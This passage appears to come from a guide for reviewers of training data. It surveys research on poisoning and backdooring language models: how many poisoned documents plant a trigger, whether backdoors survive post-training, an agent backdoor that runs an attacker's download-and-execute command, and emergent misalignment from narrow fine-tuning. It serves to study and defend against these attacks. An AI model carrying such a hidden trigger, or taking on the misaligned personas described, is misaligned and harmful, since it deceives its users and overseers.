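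The minimum count also depended on the training batch size, not just on the data. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3 8B needed about 500 poisoned ones when training used batches of 128 or more. With batches of 16, 32 or 64, the same 500 had no effect in any run. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model mainly needs many separate updates on poisoned data, since smaller batches spread the poisoned lists over more updates.

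Poisoned examples also differ in strength. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) held the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples constant, and the attack's success rate still ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples they used. *PoisonForge* (2026) reports that models learned some behaviors from only 10 examples, and that longer outputs were harder to teach. The pretraining study's figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one backdoor taught by one kind of document.

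### How far the pretraining result extends

The behaviors that Souly and colleagues planted in pretraining were simple and did little harm. A model that produces gibberish or switches to German is a nuisance, and someone would notice. More complicated behaviors may need more examples. When Bowen and colleagues tried the insecure-code backdoor on OpenAI's GPT models, most did not learn it from datasets with up to 100 poisoned examples, although GPT-4o mini learned it moderately.

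The largest model in the pretraining study had 13 billion parameters, and the team measured the main results before any post-training, which might weaken or remove the backdoor. The study therefore shows that a small number of documents can change a pretrained model, but not that they would change the assistant a customer receives.

Dilution might matter more when developers train a small model on much more text than usual, because the amount of clean data grows but the model doesn't get any better at learning from single examples. Some developers use hundreds of tokens per parameter. At the usual 20, Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens would suit a model with about 300 billion parameters, far more than the Olmo 3 models have. The pretraining runs with twice the usual text showed no sign that dilution mattered more, but they reached only about 40 tokens per parameter.

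Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained their smallest model on about 167 tokens per parameter, but their main runs used the same amount of text for every model size and poisoned 0.1% of it, so they can't show whether a constant number of poisoned documents keeps working as the corpus grows. For heavily trained models, it is reasonable to assume that a small number of poisoned documents could be enough, and to treat the figure of 250 as unproven.

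### Damage to general quality

Some effects of bad data do follow the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. They did not test a backdoor. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed a power law in the poisoned share ε:

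Δ ≈ C × ε^a

C and a are constants the researchers fit to their results. If the training loss changed smoothly with the share, theory would normally give a = 2, so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. They also drifted during training and differed between model sizes, so a developer can't apply one model's curve to another.

For any positive exponent, though, the predicted damage shrinks toward zero as the share does, so a little low-quality text in a huge corpus should do little damage. This also means that intact general quality is no evidence against a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues ran standard benchmarks on a poisoned Pythia model, every score was within one percentage point of the clean model's.

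### Choosing which figures to request

A reviewer should ask for shares, along with the total number of tokens, when the concern is how well a model handles something common, such as a language, or how much harm a batch of badly written pages has done. Counts are more useful when the concern is that a model might behave unusually in response to a particular kind of input. For pretraining, the reviewer needs the number of documents from sources that outsiders can write to, and for fine-tuning, the number of examples from each supplier.

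Reviewers need both the count and the share for preference data, and for any fine-tuning set that shows good and bad responses to the same kind of request. They should calculate the share within that kind of request. If a set of 100,000 examples has 200 harmful requests and the model complies with 100 of them, the useful figures are 100 and 50%, because the share of the whole set, 0.1%, would hide the problem.

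If a developer offers only a percentage, the reviewer can convert it:

number of documents = share × total tokens ÷ average tokens per document

Suppose the developer of the invented 260-billion-token corpus says only 0.001% of it comes from sites anyone can edit. That is 2.6 million tokens, or about 1,550 documents of 1,680 tokens each, six times the number that worked in the pretraining study. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, the same percentage would be about 35,000 documents.

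None of these studies provides a number below which a reviewer can stop looking. A set of 40 suspicious examples shouldn't pass just because 40 is less than 250, since 20 were enough to affect GPT-3.5 Turbo at a high learning rate. Even thousands of suspicious examples don't prove that a model learned anything from them. Reviewers of fine-tuning sets would also benefit from knowing the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes over the data, because each changed how much effect a given number of poisoned examples had.

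## Checking whether an effect planted in pretraining survives later training

Planted documents would matter less if post-training removed what they taught, and there is some reason to hope that it does. Post-training comes last and strongly influences how the model answers users. Neural networks also tend to lose earlier learning when they are then trained on different material. Reviewers cannot check billions of web pages, but developers choose the post-training data themselves, and a person can realistically read a good part of it.

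Clean data rarely contains the trigger, so supervised fine-tuning weakens a backdoor only as a side effect of changes made for other inputs. Experiments are needed to measure how large that side effect is. Reinforcement learning can penalize a bad answer only after the model gives one, so it has nothing to penalize if the backdoor stays inactive during training.

### Early evidence on persistence

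Evan Hubinger and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and insecure code when it gave the next, then applied standard safety training. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behavior) did not reliably remove this backdoor, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognizing the trigger, so inputs that merely resembled it became less likely to expose the behavior.

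Hubinger and colleagues installed their backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Their result shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not that a small number of web pages could plant one as durable.

Later attempts to replicate the result with open Llama models have had mixed results. Whether safety fine-tuning removed the backdoor depended on the model and on details of how the replicators had installed it, and some backdoors disappeared and then came back with further training. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a more deliberate removal method on an 8-billion-parameter agent. They planted a backdoor by fine-tuning, then fine-tuned again to add a second one with a trigger known to the defender. Across 115 experiments, this erased about 56% of the original backdoors.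 Training the agent to behave normally when it saw the known trigger then removed most of the rest. Ordinary post-training doesn't include this procedure, so these figures are weak evidence of what it would remove by accident.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted effects in pretraining itself. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean data. They counted an effect as persistent if the finished chat model differed measurably from an unpoisoned one. Three of the four effects they tried met that standard:

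- With the trigger present, poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts.
- A different trigger made models repeat their own prompt, which could expose private instructions. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, this leaked more text than a handwritten attack on clean models did.
- Without any trigger, models became more likely to favor a chosen product or a false fact in comparisons.

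Only the backdoor for complying with harmful requests did not persist. Poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones by the team's measure, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. One possible reason is that the safety data contained many harmful requests with acceptable answers, so post-training worked directly against this behavior. Nothing in the clean data countered gibberish in the same way. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may also have been too weak to learn the pattern properly.

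The gibberish backdoor persisted even when the poisoned share was 0.001%, or about 1 million tokens. The team tested lower rates only for this backdoor, because it was their strongest effect.

### A backdoor in an agent

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it acts on a computer. Hu and colleagues tested whether pretraining documents could make an agent run an attacker's command. They built three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the design of the open Qwen3 models, and trained each on 100 billion tokens of web text. About 500,000 short documents, or 0.1% of the tokens, were poisoned. The poisoned documents linked a trigger to a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it.

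The team used only clean data after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning used about 150,000 examples, and half of the main set covered terminal commands. Preference training on safety used 9,369 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning used 200 terminal tasks with automatic checks.

They tested two kinds of trigger. The rare-string trigger is a sequence of unusual characters, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The ordinary-text trigger is any file path that contains a certain company's name. A user at that company could type one in a normal request, so the attacker would not need to do anything after the model's release. None of the paths used in the test appeared in a poisoned document.

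For each of about 1,000 prompts per trigger, the team sampled 32 outputs and checked whether they contained the complete command. The table gives the results after reinforcement learning. The percentages are averages over three training runs with different random seeds, and the ranges show the lowest and highest run.

| Trigger | Model | Success at least once in 32 tries | Range | Success on a single try |
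|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |

Models trained without poison never produced the command. The poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of outputs when the trigger was absent, and they scored close to the clean models on ordinary benchmarks.

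Clean post-training also made the backdoor easier to see. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the ordinary-text trigger succeeded 30.2% of the time on average after pretraining, with individual runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. The average rose to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and hardly changed after that. Hu and colleagues explain that a base model has not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and gives commands. Fine-tuning teaches it that format, which lets it act on the planted link. A low success rate in the base model is therefore poor evidence that the finished agent is safe.

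The count and share of poisoned documents were the same for all three models, so neither can explain the differences between them. Larger models were more affected on average, but with the rare string, each model's range overlapped with the next larger model's, and there were only three runs per size.

The post-training was also small by commercial standards. More of it, or different data, might remove more of the poison's effect. Many developers add a midtraining stage, which this experiment left out, and Hu and colleagues say nobody knows how that would affect the poison.

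### Reading a success rate that allows 32 tries

The study's main figures use Pass@32, which counts a prompt as a success if at least one of its 32 outputs contains the command. Hu and colleagues argue that this suits a deployed agent, because the agent may meet a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Pass@1, the success rate for a single output, is more useful for estimating how often the command appears the first time a user's request contains the trigger. For the largest model and the rare string, Pass@1 is 1.8%.

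If every prompt had the same chance p of success on each try, the two measures would be related like this:

Pass@32 = 1 − (1 − p)³²

In one run of the 4-billion-parameter model, the single-try rate for the rare string was 3.96%. At that rate, the formula gives a Pass@32 of about 73%, but the measured value was 20.0%. The successes were therefore concentrated in a minority of prompts, and the agent never produced the command in 32 tries on the other 80%. A tester would have done better to try many different prompts than to repeat a few.

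An attack success rate based on one output per prompt could be far below a Pass@32 figure for the same model, so reviewers should ask how many outputs the tester sampled for each prompt.

### Rules stated in prose

Hu and colleagues wrote some of their poisoned documents as conversations in which the trigger appeared and the assistant replied with the command, and others as prose that stated the rule as if documenting how a system works. The figures above come from the prose version, which was much more effective. For the largest model and the ordinary-text trigger, Pass@32 at the end of training was 92.7% with prose and 3.2% with conversations. For the rare string, it was 10.5% with prose and close to zero with conversations.

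The team suspects that poisoned conversations teach the model a pattern of response, which clean conversations in post-training can easily overwrite. The model may learn a rule stated in prose more like a fact. Post-training teaches the model to follow instructions and use a terminal but doesn't contradict the fact, and the model can apply it in a format that the poisoned documents never used.

This is a hypothesis, since the experiment compared the two kinds of document without examining what the models had learned. The format of the conversations could also have contributed. An attacker would not know how the developer marks conversation turns, so the team used different formats, which may have weakened the link.

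Either way, the result is a reason to be cautious in interpreting Zhang and colleagues' failed attempt to plant compliance with harmful requests. Their poisoned documents were all written as conversations, so the experiment does not show whether an effect planted through prose would have lasted longer.

### How little poison was enough

Half a million documents is a lot to plant. Hu and colleagues also trained models with fewer, using the prose version and one run for each setting. These are the results for the rare string after all post-training:

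| Model | Corpus | Poisoned documents | Share | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
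| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% |

The 1.4% for 2,500 documents is 14 prompts out of 1,000. It is probably a real effect of the poison, because the command contains the attacker's address, which a clean model would be unlikely to produce. But the model trained on 20 times as many poisoned documents succeeded on only 8 prompts. Hu and colleagues attribute this reversal to chance, since each figure comes from a single run. The figures can't show how the strength of the backdoor depends on the amount of poison, and they don't justify quoting 2,500 as a threshold in a review.

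The results also don't show whether the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the corpus. The largest model's corpus stayed the same size, so number and share fell together. The smaller models had smaller corpora, but model size changed too. With 50,000 planted documents each, success was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest, which doesn't fit either explanation neatly.

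No run with 250 documents produced the command, including three with the ordinary-text trigger. But about 250 were enough for the gibberish backdoor described earlier, across a wide range of corpus sizes. Several differences could explain this. An exact command is harder to learn to produce than gibberish, and Hu and colleagues measured success after post-training. Their documents were also shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 for the gibberish backdoor.

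### More pretraining on clean text

The later training can also be further pretraining on clean text. Souly and colleagues took Pythia models in which the language-switching backdoor worked almost every time and trained them on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more batches, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned data, but they had too few cases to say why. In one comparison, the backdoor that weakened faster at first was the stronger of the two after 3,000 batches.

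In another run, they poisoned the model near the end of its original training and then finished that training on clean text. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches. Such a decline slows as training continues, with about as large a drop between the 10th batch and the 100th as between the 100th and the 1,000th.

During the same run, the model quickly stopped reacting to phrases that resembled the trigger, so the backdoor became weaker but harder to find by guessing.

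When poisoned documents are scattered through a pretraining corpus, little clean training follows the last of them before pretraining ends. If 250 documents fall at random among 124,000 batches, the last one will on average come about 500 batches before the end. Any long period of clean training has to come from midtraining or later stages, and midtraining data may include web text too.

Training aimed at the planted behavior worked much better. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. The backdoor's success rate dropped almost to zero, whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions. But the team knew that the backdoor made the model write German, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't choose the training examples so well.

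### Broader tendencies

Pretraining can also leave lasting effects that don't depend on a trigger. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, adding about 1% synthetic text about AI systems behaving either well or badly to some of them. They asked the models to choose between an acceptable and a harmful action in thousands of scenarios. Before post-training, the model without added text chose the harmful action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about good behavior and 51% for the one trained on text about bad behavior.

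All the models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good stories chose the harmful action 9% of the time, versus 34% for the model without added text. So the benefit lasted through far more post-training than Hu and colleagues used.

The bad stories had a less predictable effect. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout pretraining chose the harmful action less often than the model without added text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the behavior easier for post-training to correct. When they added such stories only late in base training, some of the harm lasted. Each kind of model was trained only once, and 1% of a corpus is far more than a few hundred documents. Still, a reviewer can't assume that post-training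 will preserve the ranking of pretraining effects, or even their direction.

### When a reviewer sees only clean post-training data

A reviewer who checked every fine-tuning example, preference pair and reinforcement-learning task would find no problem in the data for the agents that Hu and colleagues built, because their post-training data was clean. The largest agent would still produce the attacker's command in about half of its outputs when a request contained the ordinary-text trigger.

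The reviewer can reasonably conclude that the post-training data did not plant a backdoor. To conclude that post-training removed a backdoor planted in pretraining, the reviewer needs separate evidence, such as the finished model's results on inputs known to activate that backdoor. Ordinary benchmark scores and tests of the base model are not enough.

Clean data counts for more when it directly contradicts the behavior the reviewer is worried about. Thousands of examples of appropriate refusals are relevant to a concern about compliance with harmful requests, though *Sleeper Agents* gives reason not to treat them as proof. If the concern is that the model will produce an unknown command in response to an unknown phrase, the clean data is unlikely to include any example that addresses it.

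The evidence that a backdoor can survive in an agent is strong for half a million poisoned documents but weak for a few thousand. It doesn't show that a model trained on unchecked web data probably has a backdoor. A review could fairly say that the post-training data is clean and that the effect of any poison in pretraining has not been tested.

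## Judging small fine-tuning sets that change behavior broadly

Even a reviewer who reads every example in a small fine-tuning set can miss their combined effect on the model. Researchers trained one model only to write flawed code, and it then suggested murder to a user who was tired of her husband. Others trained a model only on economics, and its answers about criminal justice changed too.

### Insecure code

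In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment about it. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of similar requests. It also praised Nazi ideology and gave illegal advice in reply to harmless questions unrelated to programming. The team named this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behavior that follows training on narrow examples of bad conduct.

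The researchers measured misalignment by asking the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored the answers for harm, and the team excluded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. The rate also depends heavily on which questions are asked. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the GPT-4o rate was only 6% on a wider set of 48 questions.

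The team also trained models for comparison. One learned from secure code and did not become misaligned. Another learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its training data had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class about security. That model did not become broadly misaligned either. The code in the two insecure sets has the same flaws, so a scanner that checks only the code would rate them equally dangerous, and a reviewer has to read each answer together with its request.

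Another comparison model had learned to comply with harmful requests but did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models, which were broadly misaligned, usually still refused such requests. A model could therefore pass a safety test made up of harmful requests and still give dangerous answers to innocent questions.

Data other than code can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) wrote sets of 6,000 questions with wrong answers in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. Every set caused broad misalignment. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, so a reviewer who removes only the glaring errors may leave most of the problem in place.

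### Sets in which every example looks harmless

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the model names a bird species, always with a name that was used in the 19th century but is now out of date. After three passes over this data, the model behaved in other contexts as if it were in the 19th century. For example, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of US states as 38.

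The team calls such results weird generalization. In another experiment, they trained a model to name only Israeli dishes when asked for food, and it began to give partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. They also wrote 90 question-and-answer pairs that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a favorite composer. Each fact was harmless and true of many other people, so a reviewer who judges one example at a time would have no reason to remove any of them. But the fine-tuned model took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned.

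These sets are peculiar enough that a reader might wonder about them. The data in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) looks much more like something a company would use. The researchers wrote right-leaning and left-leaning versions of answers to 200 economics questions, in dry academic prose. The answers were factually defensible and passed content moderation. GPT-4.1 models trained on either version shifted in the matching direction on the environment, criminal justice, cultural taste and even everyday matters such as vacation planning. The researchers call this ideological generalization.

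Topics that were not openly political also produced the effect. Two sets of 62 business and finance answers, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, produced about three quarters of the average shift. A set of 50 answers about workplace policy, written in the style of a human-resources consultant, produced 90% of the shift that the left-leaning economics answers did. General ability hardly changed. Scores on a school mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of the original model's.

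When Graham and colleagues asked open-ended, non-leading questions about social groups, 28% of the answers from the right-leaning economics model contained extreme content, compared with none from the original model. However, the shift was small on an outside benchmark of political opinions, and the average shift was also smaller in Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google.

Two of their variations suggest that checking facts or balancing viewpoints may not fix the problem. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on economics answers written to be balanced still moved it to the right of its starting point. In a separate experiment on food safety, the researchers kept the answers accurate and changed only the tone, to that of a wellness magazine. The resulting model pushed back less against users' dangerous delusions, and its score fell from 0.74 to 0.58.

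### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The teaching control suggests that a model learns from the intent its answers imply. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's code without a word is probably malicious, while someone who supplies flawed code for a class is just being helpful. Betley and colleagues put the same idea in terms of probability when they explained the bird names:

P(persona | data) ∝ P(data | persona) × P(persona)

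Here a persona is a consistent way of answering. The formula means that a persona becomes more probable after training if it makes the training answers likely and was already plausible. A modern assistant would almost never give only outdated bird names. Even if it gave an outdated name half the time, the chance of 208 in a row would be less than 1 in 10⁶². So a small training set can be overwhelming evidence for a persona if all its examples support that same persona.

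A speaker who is Victorian only when discussing birds would fit the data as well as one who is always Victorian. The researchers suggest that the model adopts the consistently Victorian persona because its pretraining data contained many 19th-century speakers and practically none who were Victorian only about birds. Earlier work on bad medical advice fits this explanation, since learning to misbehave only within medicine required larger changes to the weights than learning to misbehave generally. The researchers offer the explanation after the fact and say they have no theory that predicts what a new dataset will do.

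Wang and colleagues looked for such personas inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into separate features, each of which tends to respond to one sort of text. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning on wrong answers, then strengthened each one to see its effect. They named the most powerful one the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature may also be useful for monitoring.

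One proposed explanation is that the model learns many characters in pretraining, and that training on bad advice amplifies the ones who would give it. Reinforcement learning experiments offer some support, because models rewarded for wrong answers also became misaligned, even though a reward is only a number and contains far less information than 6,000 written examples. That result would be easier to explain if the model had already learned the character in pretraining.

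Nadaf tested an open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any fine-tuning on bad data. The model read the same response twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. Because the response was identical, any difference in the model's internal activity reflected the description of the speaker. Repeating this gave a small set of directions, or subspace, for each of four fields: medicine, finance, sports and code. The four subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

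Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the subspace from its activity at every step. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the rate as high as 45.4%.

The removal also eliminated the behavior that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach, as the score for giving bad advice on the training topic fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf acknowledges that the procedure may just have prevented the model from representing a bad character. The experiment therefore shows that the subspace matters to misconduct in this model, but it doesn't isolate why training on a narrow topic changes behavior broadly.

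The role of intent is also less settled than the original control suggests. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen on the two code datasets, the models trained on code for teaching gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the models trained on unrequested insecure code. In GPT-4o, the models trained on unrequested insecure code were misaligned more often. Intent did have a small effect in the expected direction on Qwen's first training update, but that effect did not appear in the models' answers.

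In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that in most cases misalignment increased as the model fit the narrow data more closely. Using a set of risky financial advice, they tried different learning-rate schedules to find one that would let the model learn the advice equally well but behave better elsewhere, but none made a meaningful difference. These results are compatible with the persona explanation, and they give reviewers a reason to ask how long the developer trained on a set as well as what is in it.

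Stopping fine-tuning early does not reliably prevent broad changes in behavior. Betley and colleagues tracked an open Qwen coding model through fine-tuning and found that the secure and insecure versions began to differ in their broader behavior after about 40 updates. The model had started learning the coding task before then but was still improving at it afterward, so the developer could not have stopped at a point that kept the full skill and avoided the broader change.

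### The share of bad examples

The OpenAI team also mixed correct and incorrect answers in fine-tuning sets of 6,000 examples each. For subtly wrong health advice, mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad data, or 1,500 examples. For insecure code, it took 75%, or 4,500 examples. Smaller shares produced no misalignment on the team's test, which used 44 questions and a stricter standard than the original eight-question test.

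Because the total is fixed, these mixtures can't separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of their share. Graham and colleagues retrained their economics models with one generic assistant example added for each economics example, which halved the share of economics data without reducing its amount. The left-leaning model kept only about half of its shift, and the right-leaning model still differed significantly from the original in just 2 of 10 areas. So the number of examples alone doesn't determine the effect, unlike with the backdoors, which 50 to 90 examples could plant in a set of any size up to 100,000.

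The probability formula may explain the difference. A malicious adviser would be unlikely to give correct answers three quarters of the time, so each correct answer is evidence against that persona. Clean examples without the trigger are not similar evidence against a backdoor.

The 25% figure is not a safe limit. Wang and colleagues say explicitly that it is not a lower bound, and it depends heavily on the data, as the difference between health and code shows. Clean examples can also leave the persona intact in some contexts. When the bird-name team gave the Hitler examples distinctive formatting and mixed them into a set that was 97% ordinary examples, the persona appeared only when prompts used that formatting. This is conditional misalignment, in which bad behavior appears only when a prompt resembles the context of the bad training examples.

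### Bad data spread over several domains

Tables describing a fine-tuning set usually divide it by subject, so it matters whether bad examples do more harm concentrated in one subject or spread over many. Nadaf trained one model on 230,447 tokens of bad data mixed from all four subjects, then trained a separate model on each subject's portion and added their weight changes to make a combined model. Nadaf measured how much training raised the log-probability of a fixed list of misaligned answers, in nats (natural-log units). The increase was 128.2 for the mixture and 115.6 for the combined model, so spreading the bad data increased the effect beyond what the separate parts could explain.

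The result is fragile. Training on a mixture of harmless data from the same number of fields produced 115.2 on this measure, so most of the movement did not come from bad conduct in the data. The comparison with the combined model reversed when Nadaf also accounted for how probable well-behaved answers had become. The four-field model's judged answers were misaligned 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for single fields, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Training on a mixture of only code and finance produced a misalignment rate of 41.0%.

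Even so, a table by domain can make scattered bad examples look harmless, and none of this suggests that they are. Suppose a set has 6,000 examples, split evenly across four domains, and 1,200 are bad. If all the bad examples are in health, 80% of that domain is bad. If they are spread evenly, 20% of each domain is bad. A reviewer who rejects any domain with more than 25% bad data would catch the concentrated version and accept the scattered one. Both sets are 20% bad overall, and the scattered one would probably do more damage on Nadaf's main measure.

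The table would be identical in the two cases because it counts examples by subject. A more useful table would have a column for examples of bad conduct in each domain, with a total. The definition of bad conduct should be the same across domains, so that a concealed flaw in code and a concealed risk in financial advice are counted in the same column.

### Misalignment rates and the questions behind them

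In August 2026, Li, Dai and colleagues at the University of Chicago disputed the idea that these models turn generally evil. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they took 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations and used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how close each prompt was to the training data. After fine-tuning, the closest prompts drew the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73.

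That figure probably overstates how well one could predict the answer to a single prompt, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 before calculating the correlation and reported the layer of each network where it was strongest. Still, the pattern appeared in all 12 combinations. It was absent or inconsistent when they instead instructed the original models to act evil, which suggests that fine-tuning does something different from switching the whole model to a new character.

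Format mattered as well as content. Rewriting the same material in another form, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. Betley and colleagues had seen a related effect in their insecure-code models. The misalignment rate rose when they asked the models to answer in the form of a Python program, even in models that had seemed unaffected when asked the ordinary questions.

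Li and colleagues also found that the internal directions associated with misalignment were similar in models trained on medical and financial advice (a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical) but unrelated in models trained on medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%. These findings limit how far Nadaf's results extend. Nadaf found that separately trained models had moved in nearly the same direction, but all of those models had learned from advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports.

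A low rate on general questions may only mean that the questions were far from the training data. A reviewer's test should therefore include some questions that resemble the fine-tuning set in subject and format, and some that don't.

A single rate has another weakness, which Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, examined in November. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested eight behaviors separately, among them deception, discrimination and flattery of the user. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data. For each behavior, they expressed the change as a fraction of how much worse the model could have become:

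Δ = (r_after − r_before) ÷ (1 − r_before)

Here r is the rate of the bad behavior. A model that deceives in 50% of its answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterward has a Δ of 0.2, as does one that goes from 0% to 20%.

Averaged over behaviors and datasets, Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Ministral's scores on tests of general ability also fell by 6.7 percentage points, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. The fine-tuning method left much of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture untouched, which could explain why its Δ was near zero. The team trained each combination only once.

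The original eight questions ranked the fine-tuned models reasonably well by overall change but were much worse at showing which behaviors had changed. Among pairs of models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. The eight models fine-tuned on the insecure-code dataset averaged 0.00 on the eight questions, yet discrimination rose by 0.18. A developer who reports no emergent misalignment may therefore be accurate about the eight questions, but a bank worried about discrimination would need the result for that behavior.

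### Ordinary human mistakes

Most of these datasets came from language models that researchers had instructed to produce bad answers, whereas customers' data is more likely to contain honest errors. Wang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written data: 6,000 vulnerable functions from real software and about 5,000 poor answers to mathematics questions. Once they excluded models that had become too incoherent, misalignment was below 1% for every human-written dataset.

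The models that gave misaligned answers usually rambled too, and good human data had nearly the same effect as bad. The toxic persona feature was not very active. When GPT-4o lightly reworded the human answers, both the incoherence and the misalignment decreased. The team concludes that this is probably a different problem, caused by training a model on text unlike its own, although they don't rule out true emergent misalignment from human data.

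Zhang and colleagues got a more worrying result with Qwen models. They collected human answers to chemistry questions from a question-and-answer site and made one set from the answers users had rated highest and another from those rated lowest. Fine-tuning on either set caused broad misalignment, and the low-rated answers caused more.

The two studies used different models and tests, so their results may differ for reasons other than the data. In both, good human answers could produce some of the effect, which errors can't explain. Fine-tuning may produce it by eroding a model's earlier safety training. For a company adapting a model to its own support tickets, correcting mistakes is sensible but may not prevent the model's behavior from changing on other tasks. An occasional honest mistake is much weaker evidence of bad character than thousands of answers written by a model told to mislead.

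### Small sets that improve behavior

The same kind of spread can be useful. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Anthropic describes training its Claude models on a small set of conversations in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma. The model's rate of misaligned actions fell to zero on a quite different test, in which it acted as an agent, used tools, and faced its own dilemma in a fictional scenario. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably also improved alignment. These improvements lasted through reinforcement learning.

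*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that when developers train a model on scenarios similar to the test, the measured behavior becomes rarer, but separate audits find as much misalignment as before. This makes the test less useful, because a good score is now only weak evidence of how the model behaves in other situations.

The effects of training on documents do not always generalize well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results. The company trained a model on the documents about misbehaving AI that Tice and colleagues had used. The model became less aligned in situations similar to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning. In more realistic tests, models trained on documents about good behavior scored about the same as models trained on documents about bad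 behavior.

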